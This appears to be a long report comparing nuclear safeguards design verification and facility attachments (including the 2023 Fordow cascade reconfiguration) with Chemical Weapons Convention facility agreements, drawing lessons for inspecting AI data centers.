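| Heavy-water reactor at Arak | Building work on every floor, but no further progress in installing essential equipment | No closer than at the previous report |
| Plant for enriched uranium powder | First-stage installation advancing slowly, with the main process reactor still missing | Unable to make powder by the new process |
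| Line for uranium tetrafluoride at a fuel plate factory | First-stage equipment installed but not tested, with no progress on the other two stages | Unable to complete the process |
| Uranium metal line at Isfahan | Equipment ready since November 2021, but no nuclear material introduced | Able to start when the operator chose |

A satellite image of Arak would have shown an active construction site, but little about when the reactor could start. Engineers had already removed the calandria, the vessel that holds the reactor's core, and made it inoperable under the 2015 nuclear deal. The metal line at Isfahan, by contrast, had all its equipment, so the equipment list could not give inspectors any further warning, and they had to watch for uranium to arrive.

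The agency bases the list on the design the state has declared, so equipment for a secret second purpose will be missing unless the examiners think of that purpose themselves. For a data center, the most useful items to list would probably be the switches and cables that join separate racks into one cluster, because they determine how many chips can work on the same job.

### Drawings, lasers and the plant at Rokkasho

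Inspectors' basic method is to walk through the plant with the drawings, tracing pipes, counting machines, measuring rooms and asking the operator about anything that does not match. This works well for a storage hall, but less well for a room with hundreds of similar pipes, where even a careful inspector could miss a new connection.

Laser scanning helps in such rooms. The scanner measures the distance to the surrounding surfaces at a great many points, and software turns the measurements into a three-dimensional model. If inspectors scan the same room on a later visit, the software can compare the two models and mark whatever has moved, appeared or disappeared, though inspectors still have to find out why. The scanner records only surfaces, so it cannot show what is flowing through a pipe or find a pipe inside a wall.

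Where inspectors cannot go, verification depends on instruments, and designers need to leave room for them. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan is the best-known large case. According to Whitlock, it was the first commercial-scale plant of its kind in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Starting in the late 1980s, the agency worked with the operator, the Japanese authorities and Japanese researchers to develop its safeguards approach while the plant was being designed and built. They produced monitoring and sampling systems that run without an inspector present. Some of the equipment is independent and some is for joint use, which saves money but requires the agency to make sure that the operator cannot alter the readings.

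Canada's CANDU reactors needed a similar solution from the late 1970s because they refuel while running, and inspectors cannot reach the fuel between the core and the spent fuel pool. Canadian researchers helped develop fuel bundle counters and monitors that detect fuel leaving the core, and both became part of the standard design.

Whitlock, who works for the IAEA, uses both cases to promote "safeguards by design", a voluntary practice in which designers consider inspection from the beginning. He points out that adding brackets, cable conduits and holes through walls costs little early in the design but a lot once the design is final or the plant is built. The argument is convincing for a reprocessing plant with thick concrete walls, although he gives no figures for the savings. It is weaker for a data center, where nothing is radioactive and technicians can reach the equipment on any working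 day. There, a visit during construction would be justified only for parts that are later hidden, such as underground cable routes and spaces behind finished walls.

### Fordow, January 2023

The Fordow enrichment plant is built into a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. Its centrifuges enrich uranium, which means they raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Each centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas and separates the isotopes only slightly, so operators pipe many centrifuges together into a cascade, where the gas gets richer in uranium-235 at each stage. They can also connect one cascade to another, which can change the level of enrichment without changing the machines.

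In November 2022, Fordow had two cascades of 166 advanced IR-6 centrifuges each. Iran had been running them separately to produce uranium enriched to 5% and 20%. On 19 November it informed the agency that it intended to enrich to 60%, and that an updated questionnaire was "available at the facility". Inspectors made a preliminary examination there the next day. Iran described a new mode of operation in which the two cascades would be interconnected to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. On 22 November inspectors verified that the cascades were running this way.

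The agency was dissatisfied even with this declared change. Production had begun by 21 November, two days after Iran announced it, and the agency reminded Iran to give it enough notice to adjust its procedures. On 25 November, the agency told Iran that it would inspect Fordow more often and more intensively.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), a report of 1 February, describes how inspectors on an unannounced inspection on 21 January found the two cascades interconnected in a way that was "substantially different" from the declared mode. The feed and product were still as declared, at 5% and 60%. Iran then told the agency that it had made the change on 16 January, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day had ended.

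The agency did not describe the new connection in detail, but two footnotes in its report of 28 February suggest that Iran had reversed the order of the two cascades. One cascade had modified sub-headers, pipework that makes it easier to change the cascade's configuration. The 60% product came from the other cascade in the arrangement inspectors had verified in November, but from the one with modified sub-headers in the arrangement they found in January.

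On 23 January the agency wrote to Iran that failing to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45 of Iran's safeguards agreement, and asked for an updated questionnaire. Iran had disputed for years whether it was bound by the modified Code 3.1, but Article 45 is in the agreement itself, so the agency could object without resolving that dispute.

Inspectors returned to Fordow on 25 January, received a questionnaire that reflected the new mode, examined it, and verified the plant against it during the same visit. The agency's later report dates an updated questionnaire to 25 February. This may be an error, or Iran may have submitted a second update, since the February document also covered the types of centrifuge planned for the plant's other wing.

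#### Iran's explanation

Iran publicly said that an inspector had reported the changes by mistake and that the matter was resolved, according to *Iran*, an AFP report in L'Orient Today. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, complained that the Director General had nevertheless released the issue to the media. The United States, Britain, France and Germany described Iran's position differently. In a joint statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, they called Iran's claim that it had made the change in error "inadequate."

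The claim that the inspector was mistaken is hard to believe. By the agency's account, Iran itself gave the date of the switch and then supplied a questionnaire describing the new arrangement, which would have been unnecessary if the inspector had misread the pipes. It is harder to say whether the failure to notify was deliberate. Switching just after inspectors had left looks suspicious, but an operator might also wait for them to leave before starting technical work.

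#### What changed afterwards

On 22 January, the day after the discovery, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where the operator samples the product. The samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, close to the roughly 90% usually associated with weapons. Iran attributed them to "unintended fluctuations" while it was starting 60% production or replacing a feed cylinder. On 26 February the agency sampled the cylinder that had collected the product since November and found that it was enriched to no more than 60%. In May the agency closed the inquiry, according to the Associated Press (Liechtenstein, 2023, *International Atomic Energy Agency Reports Seen by AP Say Iran Resolves 2*). The agency had concluded that Iran's explanation was "not inconsistent" with its data, which does not confirm that the explanation was right.

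The agency also told Iran on 1 February that it would again increase the frequency and intensity of its work at Fordow, and on 23 February Iran agreed to facilitate this. Later in 2023 the agency installed an enrichment monitor at Fordow for the first time. Director General Rafael Grossi said the monitor would help detect variations in enrichment more quickly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief*.

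The five-day delay made little difference to the quantity of material. Fordow produced 19.2 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60% between 21 November and 13 February. At that average rate, it would produce about 1.1 kg in five days, containing less than half a kilogram of uranium-235. The agency's "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might make a bomb, is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Director General considered it more serious that an unannounced change undermined the agency's ability to adjust its safeguards at the plant.

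Fordow is probably the closest nuclear parallel to a change in cluster configuration. Both cascades were in the declared place with the declared number of machines, so counting centrifuges would not have revealed the change. Inspectors had to know how the machines were connected and have a current description to compare with what they saw. An operator may be able to divide a compute cluster in a new way without moving any cables, which would leave even less for an inspector to see.

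### Between visits and beyond the fence

In February 2023 the agency presented the events at Fordow as proof that it could detect changes in a timely manner. That is fair for Fordow, where it carried out two unannounced inspections within five days, but few sites receive this much attention. The agency's verification activities in 2024 averaged slightly more than two per site, including ordinary inspections as well as design verification. If inspectors visited a plant every six months on predictable dates, an operator could change the pipework the day after they left, run the altered plant for most of the six months and restore the old arrangement before they returned. Random visits make this riskier for the operator, but inspectors still can't see how the plant was arranged between visits.

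Cameras, seals and monitors can cover some of the time between visits, as long as they keep working. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed 27 cameras and other equipment that monitored activities covered by the 2015 deal, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts. The following February, the IAEA reported that it could no longer restore its continuous record of centrifuge production, even if Iran cooperated fully. It would have to establish a new baseline, and could not rule out that Iran had produced far more centrifuges in the meantime. Even a complete count of the centrifuges at Fordow would therefore not show how many others Iran had.

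Design verification is also limited to facilities that the state has declared. Under the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that many states have accepted, inspectors who are at a site to verify a design can ask to see any other place on that site, normally with two hours' notice. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, so the agency did not have this option at Fordow.

All these methods require the state to let inspectors in. In November 2022 Iran made its updated questionnaires available at the plants, so inspectors had to go there to read the new design as well as to check it. By 2026 they had no access to Fordow.

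## What a nuclear facility attachment contains and how it is changed

After the IAEA examines a plant's design, it must agree with the state on the terms of routine inspections, which they set out in a facility attachment. The attachment specifies where inspectors may go, what they may measure or seal, what the operator must record, and which changes to the plant need advance notice. States rarely publish finished attachments, but model texts, national regulations and old drafts show fairly well what an attachment contains.

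### What the two sides have to settle

The NRC's *§ 75.15 Facility attachments*, an American regulation, comes close to a table of contents. It lists the matters that a plant's license must cover, either directly or by reference to the attachment:

- the material balance areas;
- the types of modification that the owner must report in advance;
- how much detail about isotopes the owner includes in reports and advance notices;
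- the explanatory notes that accompany reports of stock changes;
- the size of loss, and the changes in containment, that require a special report;
- what the operator must do when an inspector asks, and how to document requests about expenses.

The IAEA's model for the general part of the subsidiary arrangements leaves several more decisions to the attachment. The two sides choose how often staff take a physical inventory, and whether they report stock changes one by one or in a consolidated list. The agency must also send the state a summary of each inspection's results within 60 days, unless the attachment sets another period, and a state that disagrees should say so within 30 days.

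Many of these terms follow from answers on the questionnaire. The IAEA's INFCIRC/153 gives the agency criteria for defining material balance areas from the facility's layout. The size of an area should depend on how accurately staff can measure what passes through it. If a reprocessing plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the error is 8 kg, the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Dividing the plant into smaller areas helps to show where a loss occurred, though it does not improve the instruments. The agency should also use walls, seals and cameras where they allow it to measure at fewer points, and it may combine several of the operator's areas into one.

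### A power station as an example

The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements" Supplementing the Agreement* (1979) gives worked examples of inspection effort for facilities in the United Kingdom. The simplest is a power station with graphite reactors that refuel while running. It holds about 900 tonnes of natural uranium and uses 120 tonnes a year. The inspection figures below come from that draft, and the rest of the example is a plausible reconstruction from the model texts.

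The operator says on the questionnaire that fuel arrives as intact, numbered elements, goes into the reactors, then cools in a pond before leaving the site. Staff count the elements and never cut them open, so the agency can treat the whole station as one material balance area. The agency needs two measurement points for the flow of material, where fuel arrives and where it leaves. It needs three more for the stock: the fresh fuel store, the reactors and the pond.

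The attachment then describes the records for that area. Under INFCIRC/153, the operator keeps them for at least five years. Accounting records identify each batch and give the date of every change, while operating records explain how staff arrived at the figures. After each physical inventory, the state sends a material balance report, whose central calculation is simple:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − stock found at the end*

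Real reports use weights, but counting fuel elements makes the calculation easier to follow. If the station starts with 80,000 elements, receives 10,000 and ships 9,000, its books should list 81,000. If staff count 80,996, four are missing. Even a small shortfall is alarming at a station that only moves whole elements, whereas a reprocessing plant always has some measurement error, so the loss limit belongs in the attachment and not in the general part. Under the model text, the state has 72 hours to send a special report if a loss exceeds the limit or if the containment changes unexpectedly, for example if someone finds an undeclared opening in the wall of the fuel store.

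Under INFCIRC/153, the agency may install its own equipment or apply seals only "if so agreed and specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements", so seals and cameras need particular care when the attachment is written. Since this station can refuel on any day, the most valuable place for a camera is probably the route between the reactors and the pond. An inspector who later notices that a camera should have gone somewhere else cannot move it without agreement.

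The British draft allocates the inspectors' time as follows.

| Activity at the power station | Events per year | Euratom person-days | IAEA person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel arriving | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel leaving | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Examination of records | – | 10 | 10 |
| Check of the physical inventory | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Measurements that leave the fuel intact | – | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 50 | 48 |

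Sealing fuel at the factory where it is made saves 30 inspection visits a year at the site that receives it, because the sealed fuel takes no inspection time when it arrives.

The IAEA's 48 days are just within the 50 that INFCIRC/153 allows for a reactor. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the limit is 30 × √*E* person-days a year or 1.5 person-years, whichever is larger. *E* is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms", a unit that weights nuclear material by its strategic importance. For plutonium, an effective kilogram is an ordinary kilogram. Because of the square root, a plant above the minimum that handles four times as much plutonium as another has only twice the inspection limit.

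Another British example is a factory making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, with 300 kg of plutonium. The formula gives a limit of about 520 days, and the draft included 500 for the IAEA. For a reprocessing plant with 1,000 kg, the limit is about 949 days, and the draft included 630. So, at least for the reactor and the fuel factory, the limits were not far above what the negotiators thought they needed in 1979.

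The last part of the attachment lists the changes that require notice. For this station, it might include a new type of fuel, a modified refueling machine or another exit from the pond building. The British draft required information on a listed change at least 15 days before completion, compared with 180 days in the American rule, but the notice had to include a proposal for amending the attachment. The design of a new facility was due 30 days before operation, together with a complete proposal for its attachment. Requiring these proposals is a good rule because it makes it harder to update the description of a plant and forget the inspection terms that depend on it.

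### Ninety days, and what inspectors do in the meantime

Paragraph 39 of INFCIRC/153 requires the agency and the state to make subsidiary arrangements, which they can change by agreement without amending the treaty-level text. Under paragraph 40, the arrangements should enter into force together with the safeguards agreement or as soon as possible afterwards. Both sides must "make every effort" to achieve this within 90 days, and can set a later date only if both agree. The state must promptly supply the information needed to complete the arrangements.

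Ninety days is little time for a country with many plants. If a state used all 60 days allowed for its questionnaires, the agency would have 30 days to study the designs and negotiate every attachment with the state. Paragraph 40 has no penalty for missing the 90-day target and no standard terms that would apply automatically.

Once the safeguards agreement is in force, the agency may apply its procedures to the material in the state's initial inventory without waiting for the subsidiary arrangements. It can make ad hoc inspections to check the first report and any changes since. During these inspections, until the subsidiary arrangements specify the strategic points, inspectors may go to any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present.

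A state that delays its attachment gives inspectors wider access than they would have on routine inspections, but the agency has no agreed places for its cameras and seals. Both the state and the agency therefore have a reason to finish the attachment, though the state's reason is probably weak if it expects few visits anyway.

The additional protocol handles the gap better. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) explains that subsidiary arrangements to the protocol are optional. If either the state or the agency asks for them, the two have 90 days to agree, and meanwhile the agency follows the procedures in the protocol itself. Those procedures are detailed enough to work without a further document, so neither side gains much by delaying agreement.

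Amending an attachment requires only an exchange of notes, which also sets the date the change takes effect. Under the same guidance, subsidiary arrangements do not need approval from the Board of Governors.

Some information can be changed with even less effort. The model arrangements include an annex that lists the state's facilities and balance areas, with the maximum inspection effort for each category. The agency updates this list itself, using information from the state that it has examined and verified, and sends the government each new version. Similarly, under the British arrangements, Britain unilaterally listed its eligible facilities, and the agency unilaterally listed those it had chosen to inspect. Both lists were outside the negotiated text. In both cases, the drafters separated facts that change often from the rights and limits that both parties must sign.

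### When one side refuses a change

The operator has the weakest position in setting the attachment's terms. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must give the operator a reasonable opportunity to help draft the attachment and any amendments, and to comment before the government agrees to them. If the operator then rejects the corresponding change to its license, the NRC can impose it by order.

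Neither the state nor the agency can impose new terms on the other, so the old ones remain in force. This protects the agency when a state wants fewer inspections, and the agency argued this point when Iran tried to return to the earlier version of Code 3.1. It also allows a state to keep an obsolete attachment.

Suppose the power station builds a second route for spent fuel, and the state refuses to allow a camera there. The state has to report the modification in advance, but the agency cannot veto the construction. The agency can examine the new design, send people to verify it and ask for consultations. If it considers the available information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection that goes beyond the routine limits, but it must consult the state first.

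Either side can also take an unresolved dispute to binding arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two elect a third. If one side fails to name its arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. This procedure seems very elaborate for a disagreement over a camera, and months of fuel movements could go unrecorded before it ended.

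The Board of Governors has stronger powers. It can call on a state to take action that is "essential and urgent" for verification, even during a dispute. If it finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, and the state cannot take that finding to arbitration. The agency therefore has few options between mild and very severe remedies when a state is merely uncooperative about one plant.

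### Euratom and a text that nobody wanted to reopen

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has had its own nuclear inspectors since long before the NPT. It also has its own site documents, which Lexaris lists as "basic technical characteristics", corresponding to the design questionnaire, and "particular safeguard provisions", corresponding roughly to the attachment. An attachment for a plant in a Euratom country therefore also has to divide the work between two inspectorates.

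Britain's subsidiary arrangements took much longer than the 90-day aim. As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain did not have to accept IAEA safeguards but offered to. Its agreement with Euratom and the IAEA entered into force on 14 August 1978, so the target for the subsidiary arrangements would have been mid-November. The European Commission did not send the draft to the Council of Ministers for approval until 31 October 1979, 443 days after the agreement took effect, and the attachments for individual plants still had to be negotiated.

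The Commission's explanatory note mentions "lengthy and difficult discussions" between Euratom and the IAEA over an earlier agreement covering seven European states without nuclear weapons. In 1971 and 1972, negotiators had worked out that agreement's rules for calculating inspection effort. The text provided for reviews to take account of experience and new technology, but nobody ever carried one out. In 1977 the Council approved joint inspection teams, which the old rules did not fit. The Commission still did not want to update the rules, because that might have jeopardized the "delicate compromises" the two inspectorates had reached in the meantime. Instead, it negotiated completely different rules for Britain and promised that they would produce the same practical results.

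Europe had an outdated text that everyone worked around. Each term was part of a bargain, and reopening one could have led the other side to reopen the rest. That risk, rather than the formal procedure, was the obstacle to changing the text. A review clause without a date or a default outcome did nothing to remove it.

At plants that enriched uranium, reprocessed fuel or handled large amounts of plutonium, Euratom and the IAEA inspected in joint teams, so the operator had only one team to deal with. The inspectors shared working papers and applied a single agreed seal where both needed one. Each body received identical copies of all the data and drew its own conclusions, so the IAEA did not have to rely on Euratom's judgment. Neither inspectorate was in charge, although requests to the operator normally went through the Euratom inspector.

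Britain later left Euratom, and the British regulator, ONR, took over domestic safeguards at 23:00 on 31 December 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Arrangements on the 1979 model could not have continued unchanged, because the draft named a Euratom office in Luxembourg as a communications channel, cited a Commission regulation as the legal basis for British accounting procedures, and relied on joint teams. These provisions needed replacing even though no reactor or fuel store had changed overnight. A site document can become obsolete when the institutions it names change, and the same could happen to a data center's document whenever the center gets a new operator.

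Little public data shows whether Britain's delay was typical. The IAEA's annual report on its inspections would be the natural source, but *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) is marked for official use only. Outsiders cannot easily find out how many attachments are in force, how many are out of date, or how long they took to negotiate on average.

### Planning inspections for a whole state

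Under the traditional method, the agency sets inspection goals for each type of facility and applies them wherever such a facility exists. Under the newer state-level concept, analysts first study how a particular state could acquire material for a weapon, a method called acquisition path analysis. They then set technical objectives for those paths and write an annual plan that assigns inspectors where they are most useful.

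The agency's 2016 guidance lists three general objectives for every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement: to detect any diversion of declared material, any undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and any undeclared material or activities in the country as a whole. A facility attachment helps with the first two but is almost irrelevant to the third, because an undeclared plant does not have one.

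Finland shows how much the new method can change. STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, reported for 2017 that a state-level approach in force since 2008 had significantly reduced routine inspections. The IAEA and the European Commission together used about 25 inspection days a year. Finland had four operating power reactors, for which the INFCIRC/153 limit alone would be 200 person-days. Inspection days and person-days are not exactly the same unit, but the difference between the figures is too large for that to matter. STUK still carried out 40 inspections a year, so the international bodies were reducing their work in a country with an active national inspectorate.

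This evidence suggests that a detailed attachment matters less than it once did. The inspection effort in Finland could hardly be predicted from the limits for its reactors, and the agency can respond to new information faster by revising its plan each year than negotiators can by exchanging notes. An attachment also describes one plant in isolation. A spent fuel store deserves more attention if the country can extract plutonium, and the store's design doesn't show whether it can.

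Operators and governments still have good reasons to want fixed limits. A plant manager has to arrange escorts, stop fuel movements for an inventory and plan shutdowns around visits. A government may worry that inspectors will treat it more harshly than its neighbor because of a judgment it cannot see or contest. INFCIRC/153 supports both concerns by requiring the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards and to avoid undue interference in running facilities. After member states asked for explanations in September 2013, the Director General had to follow his first report on the concept with the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

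The agency maintains that its technical objectives stay within the scope of each state's safeguards agreement. It has a fair legal basis for varying its effort between countries. INFCIRC/153 already required it to consider the effectiveness of a state's own accounting system when deciding how often to inspect, and the British draft of 1979 listed the characteristics of the national fuel cycle as another criterion. The agency cannot use an annual plan to exceed the limits on routine inspection or to send routine inspectors beyond the agreed strategic points.

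The attachment is therefore much less useful for predicting how many inspectors will come, but it still limits what they can routinely do when they arrive. An outdated attachment does less harm in a year when only two short visits are planned, but it becomes a serious problem when the agency grows suspicious and wants a camera in a new place, because the government it suspects must first consent.

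## How facility agreements work under the Chemical Weapons Convention

In 1998 the member states of the OPCW adopted model facility agreements that contain most of the text, including complete legal clauses, and leave inspectors and governments to add the details of each site. The models also set different rules for changing different parts of an agreement. For example, a state can update a factory's working hours on its own, whereas any change to a nuclear facility attachment requires an exchange of notes.

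### Which sites need an agreement

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their military use and industrial value. Inspectors also visit "other chemical production facilities", which make ordinary organic chemicals but have equipment versatile enough to make dangerous ones. The table combines the Convention's rules on agreements with the inspection limits in the British government's guide for companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

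| Type of site | What it handles | Facility agreement | Notice of a routine inspection | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons chemicals with little or no other use | Always required | 24 hours before inspectors enter the country | No general limit |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | Required unless both sides waive it | 48 hours before they reach the site | 96 hours |
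| Schedule 3 | Former weapons chemicals and ingredients that industry uses in bulk | Only if the state asks | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours |
| Other chemical production | Ordinary organic chemicals | Only if the state asks | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours |

The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A new facility cannot start work until the state has concluded an agreement for it, and the text has no waiver. Only laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year are exempt.

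Part VII of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, covers facility agreements for Schedule 2 sites. Inspectors and the state prepare a draft during the first inspection and have 90 days afterwards to conclude the agreement. They can skip it if the state and the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, which runs the inspections, agree that it is unnecessary. A site becomes liable to inspection at ten times the quantity of chemicals that requires a declaration. A site between the two thresholds therefore files declarations but has no routine inspections and needs no agreement.

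Part VIII, on Schedule 3, reverses the default, so there is no agreement unless the inspected state requests one, according to the text FAS reproduces. Part IX has the same rule for other chemical production facilities, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site shows. The OPCW cannot insist on an agreement in either case.

A separate part of the annex covers plants that destroy chemical weapons. According to FAS, if such a plant starts up more than a year after the Convention takes effect in its country, the state must complete the facility agreement at least 180 days before startup.

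### The model for Schedule 2 plant sites

The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 2 Plant Sites* (1998) has 15 sections and 11 attachments. The sections have only seven blanks for the parties to fill in: the government, the site, the maximum number of inspectors, the language of the inspection and, on the signature page, the place, the number of copies and the language of the copies. All other details about the site go in the attachments.

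The Convention calls the whole works a "plant site" and each production facility within it a "plant". Inspectors concentrate on the declared Schedule 2 plants. Attachment 8 lists the areas they may enter and any arrangements about the scope of their work there. Under Part VII, these areas may include feed lines, control equipment, waste treatment areas, the outside of the reaction vessels and places where raw materials arrive. If inspectors want to see another part of the site, the state must follow the procedures in Attachment 8 and grant access to clarify whatever prompted the request.

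Before the inspection, the company briefs the inspectors on the site and on any changes since their last visit. According to the British guide, the team arrives with little or no knowledge of the site and its manufacturing processes, because companies do not have to declare that information. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can study the design questionnaire before traveling.

The health and safety section lets the state refuse an inspection activity it considers dangerous, but the state must offer another way to carry out the check. It "may" explain the safety reasons, so the explanation is apparently optional. A year later, OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Production Facilities* (1999) required the state to explain a refusal and the inspectors to record it. Attachment 2 covers site rules, exposure limits, protective clothing, medical screening and emergency evacuation.

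Attachment 9 should list the records that inspectors can routinely see. In the model it is a title on an otherwise empty page, so the negotiators have to write the whole list. The British guide suggests what belongs there, since it advises companies to have production records, import and export papers, sales invoices, delivery notes and stock counts ready for the previous three calendar years. Inspectors use these to calculate a mass balance, which works like the nuclear material balance but also counts what the site makes and uses up. If 5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical should remain and only 3 are in the warehouse, the company needs records, for example of waste or losses, that explain the missing 2 tonnes.

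In Attachment 10, the parties agree on where staff will take samples, preferably at points the operator already uses, and on how to handle, split and analyze the samples. Sampling is mainly meant to check that the site has no undeclared scheduled chemicals. The equipment attachment is a four-column table that lists each approved instrument, any restriction on its use, the reason for the restriction, and an alternative if the inspectors require one. This format is sensible because the company has to explain each restriction and the inspectors still have another way to do the job.

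The United States wrote its own longer version, the *Schedule 2 Model Facility Agreement* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. It keeps the same 15 sections but adds two more attachments and detailed rules on interviews and photographs. If the inspectors ask, staff divide each sample into at least four parts. One is for analysis on site, one is for the inspectors to keep in reserve for up to 60 days, and the government and the company may keep one each. Inspectors may interview employees, but a government representative is present and can limit the questions to the purpose of the inspection.

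The American version also shows the risk of putting technical detail in the main text. Its section on photographs requires a camera "of the instant development type". This was practical when film was normal, since everyone could check the pictures on the spot. But the requirement should have been in an attachment, because changing it now would require a formal amendment.

### Protecting trade secrets

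The Convention's Confidentiality Annex and the OPCW's own policy provide the general rules. In Attachment 3, the parties settle how they will classify documents, how inspectors will see confidential areas, and what may leave the site.

The American text sorts documents into three categories. Inspectors can take some documents away, use others only on site, and read the most sensitive only while someone from the government or the company watches. A jointly sealed container can hold documents for the next inspection. Because neither side can open it unnoticed, inspectors can be confident they are seeing the same documents on a later visit. Nuclear inspectors similarly need to check that designs haven't changed when a state keeps them in its own country.

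In Britain, a company can cover unrelated equipment during an inspection, log off computers, or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. It can also let the team choose one building or filing cabinet at random, so that the company cannot select the sample in advance. These methods are called managed access. The government advises companies to use them sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious. A company that hides something must still show that it is complying. At the end of the inspection, officials check that the team has erased its computer drives and is taking nothing away without the site's consent. Unauthorized disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act is a crime, with a few exceptions.

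Other governments can also ask the Secretariat for part of a site's declaration, which gives the site's name and address, its owner, its main activities and the names of its Schedule 2 chemicals. For ordinary commercial sites, this information does not include production capacity, quantities, or whether a plant is multipurpose, so a competitor that obtained it through a government would learn little that it could not find in a trade directory.

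### Who can change which part

Section 12 of the Schedule 2 model is probably the most useful part for anyone designing a document for a site that changes often, because it has different procedures depending on what needs changing.

| Part of the agreement | Who can change it | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The numbered sections | Both parties, with approval from the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states | After approval and signature, or once the state has met its internal requirements |
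| Most attachments | One authorized representative from each side | After four weeks, unless either side withdraws its consent |
| Working hours and equipment the site volunteers to lend | The state alone | No waiting period specified |
| Inspection frequency, estimated length and approximate team size | The OPCW alone | No waiting period specified |

The OPCW can therefore plan more visits to a site that worries it without asking the host government. But Part VII allows no more than two routine inspections of a Schedule 2 site per year, and each can last no longer than 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Both sides must still agree on the areas and records open to inspectors and on the sampling points, so a state can block changes to these terms, as it can in a nuclear attachment.

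In the American version, the state can also update Attachment 6, which contains information on the plant site. A change to the site's safety arrangements applies provisionally while the two sides discuss it. If they still disagree at the end of the inspection, the inspectors can note this in their findings. Work continues during the disagreement, but this rule helps only the side that wants the new safety measure.

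In 2023 the United States added an operation for separating rockets at Blue Grass, a chemical weapons destruction plant. It sent the OPCW revised information on the building that would house the work, along with the necessary amendments to the facility agreement and verification plan (OPCW, 2024). One change to the plant therefore led to revisions of both its description and the terms of inspection. The United States also submitted six updates to its initial declaration of chemical weapons that year, and Blue Grass processed its last munition on 7 July. Frequent updates are therefore possible when a government has a strong reason to finish destroying its weapons.

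### How the Schedule 1 model differs

Schedule 1 facilities handle the most dangerous chemicals, and the Convention limits their equipment as well as their output. A state may have one "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel can hold more than 100 liters. The combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 liters cannot exceed 500 liters, and the production lines must not be set up for continuous operation. Inspectors check the vessels on their first visit and can confirm their volumes by measuring them. The limits apply whatever the laboratory makes on a given day.

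OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 1 Facilities* (1998) shares many clauses with the Schedule 2 text, often word for word. The main difference is that Schedule 1 inspections cover the whole declared facility rather than selected plants within a larger site, so the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Schedule 1 Model Facility Agreement* gives inspectors unimpeded access to the entire facility.

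The Schedule 1 model also provides for permanent monitoring instruments. The parties must agree where to install them, who repairs them and how to prevent tampering. A separate section covers visits to service the monitoring system, during which the team can see only what it needs for that task. At the single small-scale facility, inspectors can attach markers to equipment to help with an inventory, but must remove them when the inspection ends. In rules from 2015, the American government allowed for instruments at Schedule 1 facilities but said it did not expect any at the sites those rules cover.

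The 1999 model for former weapons factories has another way to cover the time between visits. From closure until destruction, the state must keep a logbook of every activity at the site, control the keys, and tell the OPCW as soon as possible if anyone breaks a seal. Inspectors see the logbook at the start of each visit. A dishonest operator could leave out an entry, but inspectors can ask about any broken seal that the logbook doesn't explain.

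### What the plant owner can decide

The agreement is between a government and the OPCW, although the plant usually belongs to a company. *Facility agreements* (2015), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to notify the site's owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge before work on an agreement begins. That person can ask to help prepare the government's position. The inspectors and the American escort team then negotiate a draft during an inspection. The company can observe as far as practicable, and it can comment before the government approves the final text.

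The bureau must consider these comments but does not have to follow them. The company has more influence over whether there is an agreement. For a Schedule 3 site or an ordinary chemical plant, the government will arrange one if the company asks. For a Schedule 2 site, the Convention lets the state and the Technical Secretariat agree that none is necessary, but the US regulation in effect gives the state's part in that decision to the company.

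The phrase "owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge" lets the government deal with whichever company is available at a site with several. The rule does not cover cases where the owner wants an agreement and the occupant does not, which could be a problem at a data center with a landlord and a tenant.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), after an inspection the bureau sends the company a letter that lists any corrections to its declaration and, if relevant, gives the status of the draft agreement. The company must report its inspection costs within 90 days.

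### Plants that switch products

A multipurpose batch plant makes one product for a few days or weeks, then cleans its vessels and makes another, so a description of its equipment could soon be out of date. Declarations under the Convention largely avoid this problem because they cover what the plant does with scheduled chemicals rather than how its equipment is connected.

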